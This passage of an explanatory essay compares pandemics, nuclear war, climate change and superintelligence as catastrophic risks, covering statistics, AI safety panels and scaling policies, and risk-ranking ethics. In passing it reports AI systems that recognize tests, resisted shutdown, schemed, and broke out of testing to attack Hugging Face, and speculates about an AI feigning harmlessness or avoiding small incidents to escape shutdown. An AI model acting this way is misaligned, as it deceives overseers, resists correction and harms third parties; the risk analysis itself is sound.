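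In their February report, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also warned that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Some of their findings were soon out of date. They reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, but by September OpenAI's agents were doing some research tasks that take a skilled person days.

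The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members from all regions. The main warning in the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports that the panel also found that some systems had resisted being shut down.

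The panel responded to the Hugging Face breach with a separate brief in September. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said that all three had been present together in a real system that summer. The brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, according to the panel's web page for it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel considers it unproven that people will keep control of more capable agents, which is consistent with a rating of low confidence.

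The two bodies also define "loss of control" differently. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that the first International AI Safety Report reserved the term for cases "with no clear path to regaining control". The UN panel includes any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach could qualify under the UN definition while it lasted, but not under the report's, because staff regained control.

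Bengio has a leading role in both bodies and has publicly warned about extinction from AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully separate groups would be. Their many other members and reviewers reduce this concern. A greater difficulty is that the IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to eight years, which would be much too slow for AI. The UN panel plans annual reports, with the next due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. It published its brief within about two months of the breach.

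A good scientific panel, like good inspectors, can't make governments act. Greenhouse gas emissions have risen by more than half since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first assessment in 1990.

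## Comparing superintelligence with pandemics

A pandemic has probably killed a tenth of humanity, which neither nuclear war nor climate change has done. Historians can count the dead from real pandemics, so we depend less on models for pandemics than for the other two hazards. Like a runaway AI system, a virus copies itself and spreads without anyone's help.

### The worst pandemics on record

Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, estimates that the Black Death killed about 10 percent of the people then alive. This total combines deaths in Europe (a third of Europeans, or 5.5 percent of the world's population), the Middle East and North Africa (1.5 percent), and China (3 percent). Few Asian records survive, so the figure for China is based on a guess that the plague was half as deadly there as in Europe. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics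 in history?* (2023) gives a higher death rate for Europe, 50 to 60 percent, or about 50 million people. At that rate, the European dead alone would be 8 to 10 percent of humanity.

Estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, according to Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020). Fabiano favors the low end. The 100 million figure comes from researchers who counted about 50 million deaths, then allowed for a possible doubling without explaining why.

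The best measure of Covid-19's death toll is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier trends predicted. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) puts these at 22.1 million from 2020 to 2023, about three times the 7.0 million Covid-19 deaths that countries reported.

| Pandemic | Share of humanity killed | Same share of people today |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | About 10% | 820 million |
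| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1 to 5.4% | 80 to 440 million |
| Covid-19, 2020–2023 | About 0.3% | 23 million |

Only the Black Death reaches the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold for a global catastrophe, and Europe recovered from it.

### Pandemics larger than any on record

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and measured the intensity of each, meaning the share of the world's population it killed per year. The distribution of intensity has a heavy tail. Among the larger epidemics, one that is ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

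At the rate of outbreaks in the past two decades, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years. Covid-19 is harder to place because lockdowns and other measures held its death toll down. If it would otherwise have killed eight times as many people, an epidemic that intense should come about once in 209 years, which gives a person who lives to 100 a 38 percent chance of seeing one. New diseases may also jump from animals to people more often as people change the environment. If that happened three times as often, the chance would double to 76 percent.

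In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and estimated that one should occur at least once every 12,000 years, or a little under 1 percent per century. The historical record is too short to rule this out, because at that rate there would be about a two in three chance of seeing no such pandemic in 5,000 years. But the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape up to intensities about ninety times that of 1918, for which nobody has data. An epidemic that large might slow down as survivors became immune and frightened people avoided each other.

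Researchers also disagree about the shape of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, fitted a power law to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. Their fitted tail is so heavy that the average death toll would be infinite if the world's population were infinite. After capping the toll at the world's population, they got an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 4.9 million from averaging the recorded tolls. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that a log-normal distribution fits the same data equally well. A log-normal's tail eventually falls faster than a power law's, and its average is always finite. In Corral's analysis, only the 21 largest epidemics are consistent with a power law.

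The choice of curve matters less for planning than one might expect from the argument about infinity. About 1 in 260 epidemics that kill at least a thousand people would kill more than a billion on Cirillo and Taleb's fit, and about 1 in 400 on Corral's. Errors in the old death tolls may matter more. Cirillo and Taleb put the Black Death's toll at 137.5 million, or 35 percent of the people then alive, more than three times Fabiano's estimate. They checked that their result holds when each toll is off by 20 percent, but did not check errors as large as the gap between those two estimates.

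### Why engineered pandemics worry people more

These curves describe diseases that arose naturally. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and about 1 in 30 from engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high.

One reason for the gap is that humanity's long survival is evidence of low risk from natural diseases but not from new technology. Another is that evolution favors strains that spread, whether or not they kill, while a person who wanted to cause mass death could aim for a combination of traits that nature rarely produces. More people are also becoming able to try as biological tools get cheaper, and Grey and Segerie warn that one motivated person with AI might do what once took a team of experts.

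Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could stand in for the few hundred specialists who could help a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19.

The evidence for Ord's higher figure is thin, since nobody has ever caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and trained scientists, tried biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed to kill anyone with them. Sundaram and Mani cite a classification that rates asteroids and volcanoes as having low existential potential, but treats the potential of biological agents and AI as much more uncertain. RAND's extinction study found that isolated groups would probably escape even a very deadly pathogen. An engineered pandemic is therefore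 a strong candidate for a global catastrophe but a weaker one for extinction.

A pandemic that someone designed with the help of AI could appear in a ranking under either heading, so adding the two risks together could count it twice.

### Growth that outruns the response

Suppose an outbreak has infected 100 people when doctors notice it, and nothing slows it until governments act. The table shows how many people it will have infected by the time they act.

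| Infections double every | Governments act after 15 days | Governments act after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 280 | 800 |
| 5 days | 800 | 6,400 |
| 3 days | 3,200 | 102,400 |

Acting two weeks sooner cuts the slow outbreak to about a third of its size and the fast one to 1/32. In early 2020 the delay was longer than in either column. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, but most governments in Europe and North America waited until March to impose broad restrictions.

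Exponential growth also helps explain the heavy tail. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that the growth rates of epidemics can have a thin tail even though their death tolls have a very heavy one. Suppose an epidemic starts with *m* deaths and grows at rate *r* for a time *t*, so that the toll is *me*<sup>*rt*</sup>. If the chance that the growth rate exceeds *s* is *e*<sup>−λ*s*</sup>, then

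P(toll > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)<sup>λ/*t*</sup>

This is a power law with exponent λ/*t*, so the longer an epidemic grows unchecked, the heavier the tail. If the exponent is 0.6, a toll ten times as large is four times as rare. Stopping growth in half the time doubles the exponent to 1.2, and a toll ten times as large becomes sixteen times as rare. A quick response therefore helps most against the largest disasters.

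Software can spread much faster than any biological virus. In 2003 the number of computers infected by a worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of the machines it could infect within ten minutes, before anyone could respond. A large AI model can't spread like that, because it takes up far more space than a worm and needs specialized chips, but it could write small programs that spread that fast.

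AI's abilities grow more slowly than a computer worm spreads, but fast compared with the pace of the institutions that monitor them. At the recent rate, the tasks AI can do would become three to eight times as complex between annual reports of the UN's scientific panel.

Another similarity is that laboratory containment can fail even when researchers have good intentions. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked upstairs. The SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. The scientists were studying these viruses to protect people from them, just as OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

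### A virus cannot plan

Viruses adapt to countermeasures, but only through random mutation and selection. The variants of Covid-19 that could infect vaccinated people spread because they happened to have the right mutations. No virus can foresee a vaccine or pretend to be harmless in the laboratory, but an AI system that recognized a test might behave harmlessly so that its developers would release it.

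A virus also cannot pursue people who avoid it. In 1918 American Samoa closed its harbor and had no influenza deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa lost more than a fifth of its people. Isolation would offer much less protection against a system that could plan and had gained control of ships, factories or weapons.

A disease can do much more harm when it arrives with an opponent that has plans, as happened in the Americas. Our World in Data estimates that the Native American population fell by about 90 percent in the century after 1492, from around 54 million to 5.6 million. European diseases killed a great many people, but so did war, conquest and slavery, which also made it harder for the survivors to recover. A hostile AI system could likewise keep interfering with recovery after the first disaster.

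Other differences favor people. Developers can copy an AI model, run it through thousands of tests, examine its internal workings and retrain it. They can correct every copy on their own servers within hours, whereas vaccinating most of humanity against Covid-19 took more than a year. Some models can guard against others by monitoring their behavior or finding security flaws before attackers do. These advantages are large as long as developers control the copies and understand what they find inside them. Developers can't retrain a stolen model, and a monitoring model may share the faults of the one it watches.

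### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to how dangerous a microbe is. Staff work at an open bench at the lowest level and wear sealed suits with their own air supply at the highest. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on this system.

| Level | Biosafety: what the laboratory handles | Anthropic in 2023: what the model can do |
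|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Nothing that poses a catastrophic risk, as with a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes that pose a moderate danger | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own to a limited degree |
| 4 | Deadly microbes with no vaccine or treatment, such as the Marburg virus | Not yet defined |

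Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to classify models and applied them only to safeguards. In May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological weapons.

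The scheme had some success. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, which influenced laws in California, New York and Europe.

But in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the promise to meet its full safety standards whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Some of the strongest safeguards would need help from governments, which had done little.

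The current policy keeps the levels as names for existing protections but no longer uses them to specify future ones. Anthropic now publishes arguments that its models are safe enough. For example, its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. An argument can adapt to a new danger better than a checklist, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the company has met its own standard.

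The policy also says that Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and couldn't yet make a strong case for safety, or if all its competitors had strong protections and its own were weaker. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one. This is a reasonable response to the fear that a careful company would fall behind, but it means that several companies could each wait for the others to act first.

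The biosafety system works better because scientists usually know how dangerous a microbe is from the people it has already infected. AI developers have to judge a model before it has done any harm, and sometimes before it exists. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the announcement relied on a forecast about future models. Biologists don't have to predict how soon the next microbe will arrive to classify the one they are studying.

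### Pausing research and reporting accidents

Biologists have paused risky research several times. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers stopped experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days but waited about a year. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for some experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it resumed funding them under a new review process. These pauses gave people time to write rules, but the funding pause didn't bind laboratories that got their money elsewhere.

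AI companies have begun to try something similar. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, argues that the odds of disaster from building AI depend on what developers and governments do, and so are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Pausing releases limits misuse by customers but does less to prevent a loss of control inside a company, where a model can cause trouble before its release.

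AI regulators have also borrowed reporting rules from public health. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A problem that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in 15 days.

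Fear of the consequences can discourage reporting in both fields. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. An AI company that reports an accident may lose customers to a rival that keeps quiet, so a good reporting system needs to penalize silence and give some protection to those who report early.

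### Would a smaller disaster serve as a warning?

Some people who worry about superintelligence hope that a smaller AI disaster will frighten governments into acting before a larger one. South Korea's experience with epidemics is an encouraging example of this pattern. After an outbreak of MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. Within weeks of Covid-19 arriving, South Korea was testing thousands of people a day.

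The world as a whole learned less from Covid-19. Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The United States, which was leaving WHO, took no part. Under the agreement, participating drug makers would offer WHO a fifth of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. But the agreement opens for signature only once countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. It gives WHO no power to order travel bans or lockdowns. If more than 20 million deaths led to such a modest treaty, a smaller AI disaster might lead to very little international action.

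A disaster works best as a warning when people agree on what caused it and know how to respond. South Korean officials knew that slow testing had let MERS spread. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, so they also disagree about whether to tighten laboratory rules. After an AI disaster, developers could blame one careless company or user, and governments might fix only that problem and leave the general danger in place.

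The AI incidents of 2026 killed nobody, yet they brought a faster response than Covid-19 did. The US-Chinese incident channel and the Paris Call both followed within a few months, though neither sets a binding limit on what developers may build. Small warnings can also make people complacent if the next few alarms turn out to be minor, as happened when critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger of the 2009 swine flu.

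There might also be no warning. Suppose a disaster gets governments' attention only if it is at least a tenth as intense as the one we fear. On Marani and colleagues' curve, the first pandemic to get their attention would have roughly a 20 percent chance of being as bad as the feared one or worse. Nobody can draw such a curve for AI. Weak or careless systems will probably cause some accidents first, but a system capable of planning a takeover would have a reason to avoid any smaller disaster that might lead people to shut it down.

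## Ranking the four risks side by side

Most people who rank nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI together compare them by the probability of an existential catastrophe. Other measures can give a different order. According to a World Academy of Art and Science survey of risk reports, the Global Challenges Foundation's list for 2026 begins with climate change and biodiversity collapse.

### Ord's estimates

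The best-known ranking is in *The Precipice*, where Ord gave his best guesses for the next hundred years. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, he described how each risk had changed since he wrote the book.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe (2020) | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
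| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

Ord put the total risk from all sources at 1 in 6, with AI making up more than half of it. He gave no new estimates in 2024 because he thought none had changed much.

Ord lowered his estimate of the risk from climate change because emissions were no longer following the worst pathway and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Lower emissions had reduced the risk itself, while the narrower range showed that one danger had always been smaller than scientists thought. A commenter in the forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited* suggested that "mixed" might be a better rating for climate, given the recent record heat.

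Nuclear risk rose because Russia invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace, also withdrew. On pandemics, Covid-19 exposed weak institutions, but vaccines arrived much sooner than experts expected.

The AI entry is the most out of date. In 2024 Ord found some comfort in language models, which were not agents by nature, had been trained on a vast amount of human moral judgment, and might level off near human ability. In the November 2025 podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described models that pursued goals and sometimes schemed. Pachocki's account of models becoming superhuman at hacking also weakens the hope that they would level off. Models still encode a great deal about human values, but as Ord said in 2024, the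 difficulty is making them care about those values.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. That would put AI anywhere from 3 to 30 percent and engineered pandemics from 1 to 10 percent, so either could come first. Nuclear war and climate change would stay below both, at no more than 0.3 percent each. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* expresses doubt that anyone can be so precise, and suggests that errors of ten times or more are plausible for some of the risks. The top entry in a list of uncertain guesses is also more likely than the others to be too high, because a large overestimate is one way to reach the top.

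### A scale in six colors

Turchin and Denkenberger designed their color scale for people who need to compare risks without precise probabilities. They modeled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use for asteroids. Most colors cover a hundredfold range, because preparations for a 5 percent risk and a 25 percent risk would be nearly the same. Each color has a matching level of response.

| Color | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Response | Examples |
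|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Imminent | War footing | None when they wrote |
| Red | 10 to 100% | Rationing and strict controls | AI |
| Orange | 0.1 to 10% | Effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Nuclear war, engineered pathogens |
| Yellow | 0.001 to 0.1% | Major programs, such as a carbon tax | Climate change, natural pandemics |
| Green | 0.00001 to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroids |
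| White | Less than 0.00001% | Nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |

Many of these hazards would probably leave survivors, so the scale has to convert smaller disasters into a chance of the worst outcome. Turchin and Denkenberger do this with the two rates given earlier, at least 0.01 for a global catastrophe and 0.1 for a collapse of civilization. Multiplying their probability for each disaster by the matching rate gives the following results.

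| Hazard | Their estimate for this century | Factor | Chance of the worst outcome | Their color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.1 to 1% chance of global catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.01% | Yellow |
| Natural pandemic | 1 to 10% chance of global catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1% | Yellow |
| Nuclear war | 1 to 10% chance of collapse | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1% | Orange |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 to 10% chance of extinction | 1 | 1 to 10% | Orange |
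| Unaligned AI | 1 to 10% chance of ending all life on Earth | 1 | 1 to 10% | Red |

Probability alone explains every color except AI's. A 1 to 10 percent risk should be orange, but Turchin and Denkenberger make AI red because they consider the end of all life worse than human extinction, and they add that an AI expanding through space might prevent other civilizations from appearing. Red therefore doesn't mean that they put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more. They also let experts agree on a color when nobody can estimate the probability.

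The colors are sensitive to the factors. If only extinction counts, and we replace nuclear war's factor of 0.1 with Oman's odds of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, nuclear war falls from orange to green.

### How the order depends on who counts

Suppose one hazard has a 5 percent chance of killing 800 million people, or 40 million expected deaths, after which the survivors recover fully. Another has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction. Which hazard is worse depends on how many future lives we count. The table uses several estimates of that number from *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023).

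| Future lives counted | Assumption | Expected loss from the extinction hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only living people count | 8 million |
| 4 billion | Bostrom's future, with a 20% risk of extinction each century | 12 million |
| 30 billion | Birth rates settle at the low level many demographers expect | 38 million |
| 100 billion | Bostrom's future, with a 1% risk each century | 108 million |
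| 10<sup>16</sup> | Bostrom's future, with no further risk | 10 trillion |

The extinction hazard becomes the worse of the two once we count more than about 32 billion future lives. Bostrom's figure is hundreds of thousands of times larger, while the demographic projection is just below that threshold.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that survivors recover fully. If losing a tenth of humanity permanently reduced births by a tenth, the 800-million hazard would have a 5 percent chance of removing a tenth of all present and future lives. Its expected loss would be 0.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the extinction hazard, so it would be worse however long the future might be.

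### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, from the very large numbers. The rule is that people acting for the general good should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. With Ord's estimates, the rule puts AI first and engineered pandemics second.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case where the rule goes wrong. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 percent worse forever. If we set the value of a free future at 100, the change in expected value is

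(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse future. Under maxipok, only the first term counts, so the government is the better choice.

Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad. He also suggested that many good enough civilizations would approach the best possible one over time, in which case later generations would repair the 5 percent loss. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might not care what was best, or might choose not to find out. The example is a good reason to ask what a safeguard would lock in, even when the safeguard clearly makes extinction less likely.

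### Four disputes behind the large numbers

Thorstad's main objection is that Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long would require an extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. If the risk were 20 percent per century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries after this one.

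The difference affects spending decisions. Thorstad reexamines a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent. In one of the original models, the cost was $5 or less per year of life saved. If the background risk is 20 percent and the benefit is limited to this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life saved.

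Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Preventing extinction this century is worth less if something else will probably cause it soon afterward.

The usual reply is that we may be living in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. The forum post *Summary*, which covers Thorstad's argument, accepts that reducing risk would be overwhelmingly valuable if people could eliminate most of it and the world improved quickly. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* adds that people routinely make failures less likely. Even a 1 percent chance of Bostrom's full future is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives, which is more than enough to rank the extinction risk first. But the case then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, and not everyone thinks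 such chances should decide what we do.

In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead traces the ranking to four ethical questions. He holds that it matters that people exist in the future, that further periods of flourishing do not matter less and less, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximize expected value in gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. Given these answers, reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent priority. A different answer to any of the four questions can change the order.

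Some philosophers think that people who are never born lose nothing, so extinction is bad only for those it kills. On this view, AI's rank depends mostly on which forecast you believe. If Ord's 10 percent meant a 10 percent chance that everyone died, it would imply 820 million expected deaths among people now alive, about twenty times the 40 million in the example. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent would imply 31 million. The main difficulty with the view is that it seems to give us no reason to avoid creating people whose lives would be nothing but misery, since they don't exist yet either.

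Discounting makes future lives count for less the further away they are. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued forever and we discounted by 1 percent a year, all future births together would count as only about 13 billion lives. The expected loss from the extinction hazard would then be 21 million lives, and it would rank second.

Economists have good reasons to discount future money, since future people will probably be richer, and to allow for the chance that there will be no future people. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is very hard to defend.

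Finally, when the stakes are very large, a tiny probability can determine the ranking. A project with a one in a trillion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives would save an expected 10,000 lives, so it would rank above a project certain to save 9,000 people, even though nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from zero.

One solution is to put an upper limit on how valuable any future can be, which Forethought finds intuitive. Hardly anyone would give up a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely for a 99.9 percent risk of extinction and a small chance of something even better. A limit stops tiny probabilities from always deciding the ranking, but someone has to choose where to set it. Another reply is that the probabilities for AI aren't tiny, since published estimates are mostly between 0.1 and 25 percent. This is true of the total risk, but the chance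 that one project prevents a catastrophe may still be extremely small.

### Counting the same disaster twice

If AI helps someone design a virus, the resulting pandemic belongs under both AI and pandemics. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, pandemics have a 3 percent chance, and 2 percentage points of each are this same scenario. Adding the two gives 8 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe from either source is 6 percent, assuming at most one happens. It is reasonable to count the shared 2 points under AI when judging AI safeguards and under pandemics when judging vaccines, but a total should include them only once.

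Published lists make it easy to count the same harm twice. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US government, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its discussion of AI covers nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage as ways AI could do harm. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) describes climate change as an amplifier of other hazards, so some of its harm may appear under war or disease.

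Ord's term "unaligned AI" is also ambiguous. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious person or inadvertently upset the nuclear balance. Depending on the meaning, his 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI may overlap with his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics.

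### Weaknesses that several hazards share

A list of separate hazards can also hide the best remedies. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues) proposes describing each disaster by the vital system it damages, the way the damage spreads around the world, and the failure that let it happen. An asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption and a nuclear war start in very different ways, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Foods produced without sunlight would help in every case, and someone who considered only the top hazard would miss part of the value of these foods.

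Different hazards can also spread in similar ways. Viruses spread through airports, computer worms through digital networks, and instructions for making dangerous things through online forums. Preventing one kind of disaster can take several measures. Better veterinary monitoring might catch a virus that comes from farm animals, but not one that escapes from a laboratory. Avin and colleagues caution that a remedy doesn't deserve priority just because it addresses several hazards, since its cost and effectiveness also matter.

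Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, add a third factor, exposure, to the formula that disaster specialists use:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Vulnerability is a weakness in society, such as distrust of public authorities, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach that weakness. Hazard, vulnerability and exposure multiply, so halving a vulnerability reduces the risk as much as halving the hazard. Liu and colleagues worry that people who focus on spectacular hazards neglect slow declines and weak institutions, which they call "boring apocalypses".

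They also describe how one AI system could change several entries at once. AI surveillance might catch a terrorist making a virus, help a dictator stay in power, and reveal hidden nuclear weapons clearly enough to tempt a rival to strike first. A ranking with a single row for AI could not show that the same system lowered one risk and raised two others.

### Why the largest risk may not come first

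A ranking by size doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good. Suppose one risk means 800 million expected deaths, and another billion dollars would reduce it by 0.01 percent, saving 80,000 expected lives. If a second risk is only a tenth as large but the same money would reduce it by 0.2 percent, spending it there would save 160,000.

How much good the money does depends on whether anyone knows a remedy that works and how much others already spend. In 2020 Ord estimated that the world spent less than 0.001 percent of its output on targeted efforts to prevent existential catastrophes. At today's output, that share would be about $1 billion a year, compared with about $2 trillion a year invested in clean energy. The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal probably made each remaining dollar for nuclear peace more valuable, even apart from any change in the risk. For superintelligence,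 neglect is a strong argument for spending more, and uncertainty about which research would work is a reason to fund several approaches.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Public attention is limited too, and critics such as Lazar and colleagues have argued that extinction warnings draw it away from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read different descriptions of the risks from AI, and even those who read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich announcement that public debate about immediate and existential risks "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

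The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result to support its claim that one worry about AI usually supports another. The experiments are good evidence that the warnings don't make ordinary people forget present harms. But it is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a legislature to debate two bills. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, so their study can't show whether extinction warnings have moved research money or lawmakers' time away from present harms.

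Extinction warnings may also mobilize people less than warnings about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health mobilized them more than warnings about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. This gives campaigners a practical reason to talk about nearer harms, but how well a message mobilizes people is not evidence of how large the risk is.

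### The four risks compared

The ranking of the four risks depends on the criterion. Pandemics have the strongest historical evidence of having killed a tenth of humanity, and nuclear war has the best-supported mechanism for killing several times that many. Climate change is the best-evidenced risk overall, but the case that it would cause deaths on that scale within this century is weaker. Superintelligence has the worst possible outcome of the four, though the evidence for it is the weakest.

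The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. That is a good reason to keep the quality of evidence in its own column. Multiplying a probability by a low score for evidence would make a risk look smaller just because less is known about it.

The time available has two parts: how long people have to prepare, and how long they have to respond once the disaster begins.

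| Risk | Size | Reversibility | Quality of evidence | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | From tens of millions of deaths to about 5 billion, mostly from famine | Survivors are very likely, but rebuilding is uncertain | Good on weapons and blast, disputed on soot and famine | War could come at any time, with minutes to respond to a launch |
| Climate change | Millions to tens of millions of deaths by 2100 on central estimates, with a poorly studied upper end | Ice loss would last thousands of years, but societies could probably adapt | Very good on warming, weak on wars and social collapse | Decades to adapt, but much less time to cut emissions |
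| Pandemics | About a tenth of humanity in the worst known case, possibly more from an engineered pathogen | Societies recovered from past pandemics | Good on natural diseases, thin on engineered ones | An outbreak could start at any time, with days or weeks to contain it |
| Superintelligence | From a contained accident to the death of everyone | Possibly none, through extinction or a permanent loss of control | Disputed arguments, experiments and small incidents | Unknown, perhaps only a few years to prepare and little or no time to respond |
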